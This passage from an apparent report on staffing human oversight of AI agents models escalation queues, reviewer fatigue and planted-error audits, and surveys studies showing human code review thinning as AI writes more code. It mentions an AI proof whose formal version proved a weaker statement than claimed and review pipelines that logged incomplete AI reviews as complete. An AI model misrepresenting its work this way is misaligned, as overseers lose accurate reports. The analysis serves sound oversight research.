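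However, checking the proofs may take much less time than people would need to solve the problems themselves. Some of the problems had been open for decades, so *H* is very large, and delegation could save labour even if most of the proofs failed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but is concerned about the errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version.

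A Lean version greatly reduces the checking. The computer confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) notes that a proof may pass while assuming something impossible, proving a weaker result than intended, or relying on assumptions that somebody added because Lean's library lacked the necessary concepts. To catch such problems, the researchers had one AI model translate the Lean statements back into English and another compare the translations with the original.

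In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as the solution to a famous open problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the formal version, written in Lean, does not faithfully translate OpenAI's paper. In one place, it proves a weaker statement than the one in the paper, so the successful check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

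The mismatch may not affect the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two proofs.

Verification time also depends on what people want from the work. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it. A formal check in Lean is enough for someone who only needs to know that the statement is true, but it does not shorten the work of understanding the proof, which anyone who wants to use the ideas still has to do.

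A publisher can do more of the checking before release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding all 1,147 pages of a later proof, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Withholding the proof spares other mathematicians a long and possibly wasted review, but it also means that only five people can look for errors.

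## Turning workload into a number of reviewers

The insurer's agents escalate 100 actions an hour, and each takes 4 minutes to review, so the work occupies 6.67 people on average. Seven people on duty would have enough time for all of it, but an escalation would still wait more than 10 minutes on average before anyone opened it.

The wait comes from irregular arrivals. Three escalations may arrive in one five-minute stretch and fifteen in the next. Reviewers who sit idle when few arrive can't save that time for the queue that forms when many do. Seven reviewers can handle 105 items an hour, only five more than arrive on average, so a backlog of 20 takes about four hours to clear.

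### The Erlang C model

Erlang C is a formula for the average wait in such a queue. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer, developed it for telephone exchanges. It assumes that items arrive independently at random and wait in one line until any reviewer is free. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) similarly models an AI system's escalations as one queue that several human experts serve. It adds a penalty for delay, and each additional waiting item adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before.

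Let *a* be the load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time *t*. For the insurer, *a* is 6.67. Let *s* be the number of people at desks, which must be larger than *a*. The chance *Q* that a new item has to wait is:

B = (aˢ / s!) × s / (s − a)

Q = B / (B + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!)

The average wait, including the items that don't wait at all, is:

Q × t / (s − a)

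With eight people at desks, *B* is about 581 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 509. *Q* is therefore 581/1,090, or 53%, and the average wait is 0.53 × 4 / 1.33, or 1.6 minutes.

Most of the improvement over seven people comes from the spare capacity, *s* − *a*. Adding the eighth person quadruples it, from a third of a person to one and a third.

| People at desks | Share of time busy | Average wait | Escalations waiting over 10 minutes |
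|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 10.3 minutes | 37% |
| 8 | 83% | 1.6 minutes | 2% |
| 9 | 74% | 0.5 minutes | 0.1% |

How long an escalation can wait depends on the action. A letter can wait until the afternoon, but an agent that has found a fraudulent payment in progress may need an answer within minutes. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, requires every escalation rule to state how long the action stays reversible. The wait must be limited accordingly, and the system refuses the action if the queue is too slow. If the insurer set that limit at 10 minutes, waits would exceed it all day with seven reviewers but only occasionally with eight.

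### Where the model is too optimistic

Real review times may vary even more than Erlang C assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives a formula for a team treated as a single server, in which the average wait is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of the time per task divided by its mean. Erlang C assumes *c* = 1, which makes this factor 1. If nine reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 22, the mean would still be 4 minutes, but the factor would be 1.63. Multiplying the Erlang C wait by this factor, a standard approximation for several reviewers, raises the average wait from 1.6 to 2.6 minutes with eight reviewers, and from 10.3 to about 17 minutes with seven.

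Bartolucci and Vivo use this result to show how AI assistance can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the queue. Most tasks become quicker, but an error that gets past review may come back as a long repair task. Their argument is mathematical and they did not measure a real team, but it gives a practical reason to record the distribution of review times and not only the mean.

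The number of reviewers needed also depends on when escalations arrive. If 120 an hour arrived in the morning and 80 in the afternoon, the average would still be 100, but the morning's work would take up all of eight reviewers' time. The insurer should base its rota on the busiest hours.

Splitting the team also lengthens waits, because a free reviewer in one group can't help the other. Suppose the eight reviewers were split into two specialists and six generalists, and a fifth of the escalations had to go to the specialists. The average wait would be 3.2 minutes for a specialist and 4.3 minutes for a generalist, compared with 1.6 minutes if any reviewer could take any case.

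Two further assumptions favour the insurer. One is that claims handlers outside the team redo the rejected work, which takes 16 hours a day. If the reviewers did it themselves, the load would rise to 8.67 people, and eight reviewers would fall steadily behind. The other is that agents work on other claims while an escalation waits. If each agent instead stopped until it had a decision, then with seven reviewers escalations would fall to about 86 an hour and the average wait to about a minute, but agents would be idle about 14% of the time and get that much less work done.

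### From desks to employees

A manager who used averages alone would divide 6.67 people by 75%, the share of a shift that reviewers spend at their desks, and round up to 9 people on duty. Dividing 9 by 80%, the share of working days that reviewers are present, and rounding up gives 12 employees.

With nine people on duty, an average of 6.75 would be at their desks, and those reviewers would be busy 99% of the time. If breaks and meetings fell at random, six or fewer people would be at their desks about 40% of the time. During those times, the queue would grow by at least 10 items an hour.

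To keep eight people at desks, the insurer needs 11 on duty, which means employing 14. If those on duty took breaks at random times, six or fewer would be at desks about 11% of the time, so the insurer should also stagger breaks.

If leave, illness and training days are paid, 14 employees cost €5,040 per working day at €45 an hour. This is €6.30 per review, more than twice the €3 for the 4 minutes of reviewing. The other €3.30 pays for meetings, absences and the idle time that keeps waits short.

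The insurer can now report three supervision ratios for the same scheme: 6.3 agents per reviewer at a desk, 4.5 per reviewer on duty and 3.6 per reviewer employed. All three are below the fan-out of 7.5, a figure that leaves no room for waiting or absence.

### Patent examiners with less time

Spending less time on each item would also shorten the queue, and it costs much less than hiring more reviewers. If the seven reviewers spent 3 minutes on each item instead of 4, the average wait would fall from 10.3 minutes to 0.5, about the same as with nine careful reviewers at 4 minutes per item.

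Reviewers have a reason to do this without being told. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, reviewers do best to let more low- and medium-risk items through unchecked and spend less time on the rest.

The best evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time comes from the US Patent Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers 1.4 million applications and the roughly 9,000 examiners who decided them. An economics journal published the final version in 2017.

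The Patent Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application and cuts it by about 10% to 15% with each promotion. For inventions in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade Frakes and Wasserman studied to 23.4 at the highest. They could therefore compare the same examiners before and after a cut. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners probably weren't getting better applications.

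As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners also appeared to search less, since the share of a patent's cited earlier inventions and publications that they had found fell by 4 percentage points. Rejections for obviousness fell as a share of all rejections. They take especially long to prepare because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources.

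Patent law also favors approval. It presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who doesn't set out grounds for rejection must grant the patent. An approval screen has a similar effect if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

Promotion changes more than time, so Frakes and Wasserman tested several other explanations. Growing experience doesn't explain the pattern, because examiners who stayed at the highest grade gradually granted fewer patents. Less supervision might explain some of it, since the last two promotions let examiners sign off on more decisions alone. But grants also rose after earlier promotions that didn't give them this authority. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less.

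They could not check directly whether the additional patents were invalid. Owners were less likely to keep paying for patents granted by examiners at higher grades, which suggests that these patents were worth less. The insurer can't apply the 9 to 19 points to four-minute reviews, but it can expect hurried reviewers to search less and approve more there too.

### A simulation of tired reviewers

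Seeing too many items may also make reviewers less careful, even if they have enough time for each. Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity* but did not test it on people.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as ones that should be blocked or need a person's approval. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

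The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached its capacity, which was set at 10, 25 or 50 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
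|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too little let the AI model's mistakes through, and escalating everything exhausted the reviewer. When Turan left fatigue out and penalized missed dangers much more than false alarms, escalating almost everything had the lowest total penalty. The recommended amount of escalation therefore depends on how reviewers respond to a heavy load.

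As Turan says, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewers never recover, so a lunch break would make no difference. Turan claims only that some rate below 100% is best, not that 64% or 72% would be right elsewhere.

The insurer's 11 reviewers on duty would each handle about 73 escalations a day. On Turan's curve with a capacity of 50, a reviewer would catch only 54% of the dangerous ones by the end of the day. Real reviewers may do much better or start to tire much sooner. The insurer could find out by comparing how many errors they catch early and late in a shift.

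### Confident people who missed defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the coding study mentioned at the start, did test people. The 36 participants did six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

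Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they just repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. The supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant.

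Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in checking time. Still, timing current practice can understate how long an effective review takes, because the average of about 7.8 minutes across all 71 tasks comes mostly from reviews that failed. If the insurer's 4 minutes came from similar reviews, the work would require more than 6.67 people.

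Skill mattered as well as time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Results also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen which of their earlier solutions failed. More of their checks in the second half were relevant to the task, though they did not check more often. Feedback may have helped, but practice could explain some of the gain.

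The study used short laboratory tasks, and one participant said the low stakes had reduced their effort. Professional reviewers who are accountable for the result might check more carefully, but they might also become less careful after months of routine approvals, which a single session can't show.

### Measuring depth with planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues could tell who had missed a defect because they had planted the defects themselves. An organisation can do the same by adding items with known errors to its ordinary queue.

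The insurer might add 16 such items a day to its 800 escalations, which would take about an hour of reviewers' time. It could draw them from past mistakes, such as a payment above the policy limit or a letter to the wrong address. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses. The items should look like ordinary escalations, and the software must cancel any fake payment that a reviewer approves.

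After 12 or 13 working days, the team would have seen 200 planted errors. If they caught 160, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. With 50 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would be 67% to 89%. Each reviewer would see only one or two a day, so collecting 50 per person would take about seven weeks. The method is therefore much better for estimating the team's catch rate than for comparing individual reviewers.

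An institution can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Naito points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect, so its records can look reassuring while undetected errors increase. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 56 real escalations a day and catch 70% of planted errors. The 56 would then be about 70% of the real errors, so there would be about 80 real errors a day, and reviewers would miss about 24 of them.

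This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed one silent defect in 75% of cases and another in only 8%. A team could score well simply because the planted errors were obvious. The insurer should report the catch rate for each type of error and keep adding new types as incidents reveal them.

The planted errors also need to be clear-cut, because a reviewer who misses an item on which competent people disagree may have a different tolerance for risk rather than being careless. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The insurer should also track how often reviewers reject correct work, because somebody who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

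Reviewers may look more carefully once they know about the test. After failing a task, one participant in the coding study began to suspect traps and checked more thoroughly. This effect may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason to spread planted errors throughout the year instead of running one annual test.

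The insurer can then use the results to limit each reviewer's load. Suppose the catch rate stayed acceptable up to 60 reviews a day and fell after that. The 800 escalations would then require 14 people on duty and 18 employees in total, even though 11 on duty and 14 in total would be enough to keep the queue short. The insurer has to meet whichever requirement is higher. Until it runs the test, it knows only that 14 employees can keep up with the queue.

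### Ways to close a gap

Suppose the insurer can keep only seven people at desks. Reducing escalations from 100 an hour to 85 would cut the average wait to 1.5 minutes, about the same as adding an eighth person and leaving escalations at 100 an hour.

To have an eighth person at a desk, the insurer would need one more employee, who costs €360 a day. It could then keep doing every review in the same depth. The main drawbacks are the expense and the time it takes to recruit and train someone, which could be long for a specialist.

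Escalating fewer actions costs nothing in wages, but 120 more a day would go ahead without approval. If a tenth of those were wrong, there would be 12 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would have stopped about eight of them. A rule that released only low-risk, reversible actions, as Reid and colleagues suggest, would let fewer errors through.

Reviewing a random 85% of escalations would reduce the work by the same amount, but it would release dangerous actions as readily as harmless ones. Random sampling works better as a check on actions that have already gone ahead, because it gives an unbiased estimate of how many were wrong, and the checks can wait until reviewers are free. With 85 escalations an hour, the seven reviewers would have nearly 11 idle hours a day between them. They could check all 120 released actions in 8 of those hours, if they stopped whenever a new escalation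 arrived. However, the insurer could no longer stop those actions in advance, and the reviewers would lose most of their idle time.

Another AI system could review the escalations first and approve the easy ones. Even if it correctly approved 40% of them, the saving might be small, because the remaining 60 an hour would be harder. If each took 6 minutes, there would be enough work to keep 6 people constantly busy, only a tenth less than before. The insurer would also have to check the AI reviewer's approvals. Naito argues that a person who approves work based on an unverified AI check is certifying something nobody has reviewed.

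The software around an AI reviewer can fail too. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had a second company's AI model review a coding agent's work. The model raised a significant point in 8 of 20 cases. But they also found that their system had counted some reviews as complete when the model had received only part of the work, or when the reviewing program had ended with an error. With faults like these, the insurer's records could show that every claim had been reviewed, even if no human or AI had properly examined some of them.

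Finally, the insurer could run fewer agents. Running 42 or 43 instead of 50 would cut escalations to about 85 an hour without changing which actions people review or how carefully, but the insurer would process about 240 fewer claims a day. It could process more of those claims by pausing agents only when the queue passed a set length and letting them catch up in quieter hours. Policyholders would notice the delay within days, while a wrong payment that nobody reviewed might go unnoticed for months.

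## What happened to human review as AI wrote more code

Software companies have already faced a version of the insurer's problem, and their records show how they responded. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a *pull request* (PR), which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. The software used to manage PRs logs every review, comment and merge, so researchers can measure review coverage directly and get some evidence of its depth.

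### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI coding tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026.

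The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its PRs as AI-written. Total PR volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of PRs with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
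| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues count a review as substantive if it includes a human-written comment. This is a rough measure of depth because it counts trivial comments and misses careful reviews that have none.

People did more reviewing, even though they reviewed a smaller share of PRs. For every 100 PRs before the growth, about 39 received a substantive review. By April 2026 there were 310 PRs for every earlier 100, and 21% of them, or about 65, received one. Substantive reviews therefore rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. But on the same scale, PRs that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled.

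If the insurer's escalations and staff grew at those rates, it would have 2,480 escalations a day and 21 employees instead of 14. The reviews would take 165 hours a day, but reviewers would have only about 101 hours at their desks. They could spend 2.4 minutes on each item instead of 4, or leave almost 40% unread.

At the peak in 2025, a tenth of the software company's PRs took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure then fell. For PRs with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by sending fewer PRs through substantive review, not by reviewing them faster.

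### Which results show cause and effect

To estimate AI's effect on output, He et al. compared each developer's monthly PRs before and after they first used an AI tool. Developers started at different times, so the researchers could subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If one developer's output rose by 30% after adopting AI while colleagues' output rose by 10%, only the additional 20 percentage points would count as an effect of AI.

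This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. AI may not have caused the later growth, since productive developers may use AI more. The gain was much smaller in the company's older code, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on mature projects.

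The evidence on review is weaker because the fall in coverage is one trend at one company, with no similar company for comparison, so He and colleagues only describe it. Late in the period, management also decided to send some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. Another company with the same volume of PRs might have hired reviewers instead.

The comparison between AI-written and other PRs is also correlational. After June 2025, AI-written PRs took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other PRs by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time. But the company decides which PRs to label as AI-written, and those PRs may be harder to review for reasons other than size.

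Review coverage fell because there was more code of every kind than people could read. Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular, since AI-written PRs in the same comparison were no less likely than others to receive a human review.

### Hollowed out or reallocated

A critic could say that the company kept its human reviewers but weakened its oversight, because they examined a shrinking share of the code with any visible care. A defender could reply that the company sensibly reallocated scarce attention. Half of all PRs had received only a silent approval even before the target, and an AI reviewer may well find more errors than a colleague who just clicks "approve".

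The defender's best evidence is that quality did not visibly fall. Reverts, which are PRs that undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of all PRs than before. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after an AI-written PR was merged, its author was somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository, but was also more likely to open a new feature there. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

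These measures would probably reveal a sudden collapse in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim, but they could miss slower damage. Reverts count only the problems somebody notices, a weakness Naito also described in institutions' records. A security hole that nobody has exploited causes no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The check on follow-up fixes covers at most 14 days and counts only fixes by the original author, so it misses repairs by colleagues and failures that appear months later.

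The growing number of PRs also complicates the comparison. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, there were 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as without AI, even though reverts' share fell. Bug-fix PRs rose faster than PRs overall, to 2.6 times their level without AI. The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones.

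The case for reallocation also depends on whether the PRs people stopped reviewing were mostly harmless, which would let reviewers spend their time on riskier ones. The study does not sort PRs by risk, so it can't show whether they were. The company could find out by planting defects in PRs at several levels of risk and comparing how many its human and AI reviewers catch.

### Open-source AI projects

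*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of PRs without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for PRs with detectable AI use. In June 2026, for example, the rates were 79% and 71%.

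This gap vanishes when the analysis weights each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of PRs, with both rates for June 2026 at 78%. The weighting matters because AI-written PRs are unevenly spread across repositories. If three people merge a thousand of them a month with little review, their repository dominates a count of PRs but hardly affects an average weighted by contributors. The count of PRs is the better measure of how much AI-written code went unreviewed. For judging whether teams in general treat AI-written code differently, the contributor-weighted figure is better, and it gives little sign that they do.

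Human review declined much more clearly for accounts that submit PRs in bulk. The paper identifies 42 "fleet operators" that each merged at least 300 PRs in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' PRs in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of merged PRs rose from 5% to 15%.

By the paper's monthly counts, the share of all pull requests with a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet operators, a few very busy accounts, it stayed at about 77%. It also held up in the 332 repositories that were active throughout. The overall drop therefore comes from the fleet operators, largely in repositories that were not active in every quarter. The paper classifies these accounts by volume alone, so it doesn't establish how much of their code AI wrote.

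Comments declined more widely. On reviewed PRs without detectable AI use, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024 and 1.82 in June 2026. On those with AI use, they left 1.44 in June 2026. Much of the drop reflects longer PRs. The average reviewed PR without detectable AI use grew from about 370 to 600 lines, while comments per PR fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would read closely, so attention to the important lines may have fallen less than comments per thousand lines did.

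Many AI tools leave no trace, so the paper treats its finding of evidence of AI in 17% of PRs by mid-2026 as a minimum. Some PRs in the "non-AI" group must be AI-written, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

A third set of figures shows the same trend. Trellis (2026), a small organisation that published its own data, reports that merged PRs rose by 55% while human review comments rose by only 19%. Comments per PR therefore fell by about 23%.

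Reviewers have limited time for everything in their queue, so a large increase in AI-written PRs can also reduce the attention that human-written code receives. A study that only compares the two kinds of PR at one moment would not detect this drop.

### Who counts as a reviewer

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests (PRs) that people wrote with an AI agent to PRs that people wrote alone in popular open-source projects. Among merged PRs, 79.0% of those written with an agent received no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone.

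The gap was widest for contributors who had written none of a project's existing code. Among their merged PRs, 87% of those written with AI received no outside human feedback, compared with 23% of those written without AI. Their AI-assisted PRs took about four hours to merge on average, and the others took almost four days. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have used AI mainly for easy tasks, which need less review, but they did not test this.

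Only 1.3% of the PRs that agents submitted from their own accounts closed without any human comment or review. How the study assigns authorship may explain part of this contrast. If a developer tells an agent to write code and submits it personally, the developer is the author and their reading doesn't count as a review, but if the agent submits the same code, the developer's comments count as outside feedback.

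*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if the person who instructed the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that person doesn't. That person may understand the request better than anyone else, but may also share the agent's misunderstanding of it. An oversight scheme should therefore state whether people may approve work they asked an agent to do.

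Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written PRs, about 14%, by early 2026. This is the opposite of the trend at He and colleagues' company. Gao and colleagues published their study in January 2026, so the gap they found may partly reflect an early period when projects were unusually willing to merge agents' work without human review.

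### Whether AI review relieves reviewers

The growth in volume would matter less if AI reviewers reduced people's workload enough. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) examined this at a large multinational software company in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 people in July and August 2026.

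Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. The researchers tested four measures of how much people used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

This doesn't mean that AI review makes matters worse. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it, and they might have struggled even more without it. The survey also had few people for comparison, because nearly everyone had some contact with AI review.

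78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved the speed, though review volume may have grown even faster.

These results support both sides of the dispute over whether review is being hollowed out or reallocated. About 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and interviewees explained that AI could deal with many of the smaller faults. But 47% said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." And 62% felt that reviewing offered less opportunity for mentoring, which counting reverts would not measure.

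Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who found reviewing difficult may have been more likely to answer. All the figures are self-reported.

When asked which measures helped most, 27% of respondents put self-review before submission among their top two, and 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. Self-review can save the reviewer a good deal of work, but it takes the author time, which is also part of the oversight burden.

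### Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day

Anthropic's Claude Code team has made reallocation a stated policy. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the aim as using as little human review time as possible without increasing reverts or incidents.

The volume of code changes helps explain what happened to human review. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main shared codebase in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the growth forced engineers to replace Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, 2,500 changes would take about 417 hours a day, and 30,000 would take 5,000 hours,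 which is a full eight-hour day for 625 people.

Claude Code has a separate repository, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. As @IT describes the process, AI agents check every PR for bugs and security problems, and nobody can merge it until each finding has been fixed or dismissed with a reason. An AI classifier then decides how many people must approve it:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
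|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second classifier can trigger a human check that the risk level alone would not require. The team wants most PRs to merge with at most one person involved, and that person may be the author. These rules apply to Claude Code, so they don't show who reviews the 30,000 daily changes in the main codebase.

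When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving PRs was "still a human call." It reported that the share of PRs with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54% with the AI reviewer. NDTV's *Anthropic Launches AI-Powered Code Review To Enhance Pull Request Quality* adds that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer missed. By October, low-risk changes to Claude Code no longer needed a person's approval.

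The team's results look good on its own measures. Between June and September 2026, the number of PRs merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that developers had to revert fell by over 40%. Exactly twice as many PRs with a 40% lower revert rate would still mean 20% more reverted PRs. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, so the revert rate may miss some mistakes. The team also tracks incidents, which should catch the more serious mistakes.

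Reverts and incidents also don't measure whether anyone still understands the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. It also describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Few people could follow that many rounds, even if the final version was correct.

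*Comprehension Audits* argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. It proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to answer without AI's help. If they couldn't explain the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, auditors would need to check 17 randomly chosen contributions if a quarter of all contributions would fail, or 90 if only 5% would.

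No AI company has tried these audits. Seventeen audits, with meetings of up to 90 minutes each, would take up to about 26 hours, plus the auditors' preparation, which could take much longer. That is far less work than reading every change, but the audits test people's understanding and are not designed to catch individual defects.

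## Which measures predict whether reviewers will be provided

The insurer calculated that it needs 14 reviewers, at a cost of €5,040 per working day. The calculation doesn't show whether the insurer will hire them, or keep them when money is short. A regulator who reads the plan before launch would like to know this, because by the time a shortage appears in the queue, the agents will already be handling real claims.

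A measure predicts staffing if its value before deployment separates the schemes that were later staffed from those that weren't. To test this, researchers could record measures such as the hours per action and the planned supervision ratio for 40 oversight schemes before launch. A year later, they would check whether the reviewers were in place and doing the promised share and depth of review. Suppose 20 schemes passed and 20 failed. A high supervision ratio would be a useful warning if it had flagged 15 of the failures and only 5 of the successes, but useless if it had flagged 12 of each. Even in the first case, the sample is so small that the share of failures it catches in general could be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

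None of the research discussed so far included such a test. Most of it measured either the burden of a scheme or its staffing, and nearly always after launch. Only a handful of cases remain, and people studied many of them because something had run short. These cases can disprove the claim that a measure always predicts staffing, but they can't show how often it does.

### What the four measures would forecast

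A high number of hours per action does not reliably predict a shortage of reviewers, even though longer reviews cost more. The US Patent Office allows many hours for each application, and it still grants no patent until an examiner has decided. A moderator can read a social media post in seconds, yet some platforms have had no moderators for some languages.

Multiplying hours per action by the number of actions shows whether a plan budgets for too few reviewer hours. An insurer that needed 13,300 hours a year but budgeted for the 200 in the European Commission's cost study would be short of reviewers, whatever its intentions. But if two insurers both budgeted for 14 people and one cut its team to seven in the second year, their hours per action at launch would have been identical, so the measure could not have predicted the cut.

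The planned supervision ratio has a different weakness: it is just the staffing decision expressed as a number. A company that plans for 43 machines per person may have very capable machines or very little interest in supervising them. The ratio is informative when compared with a fan-out measured in a trial. If a reviewer could handle 7.5 agents in the trial and each reviewer is assigned 20 under the plan, the reviewers can't provide the promised oversight.

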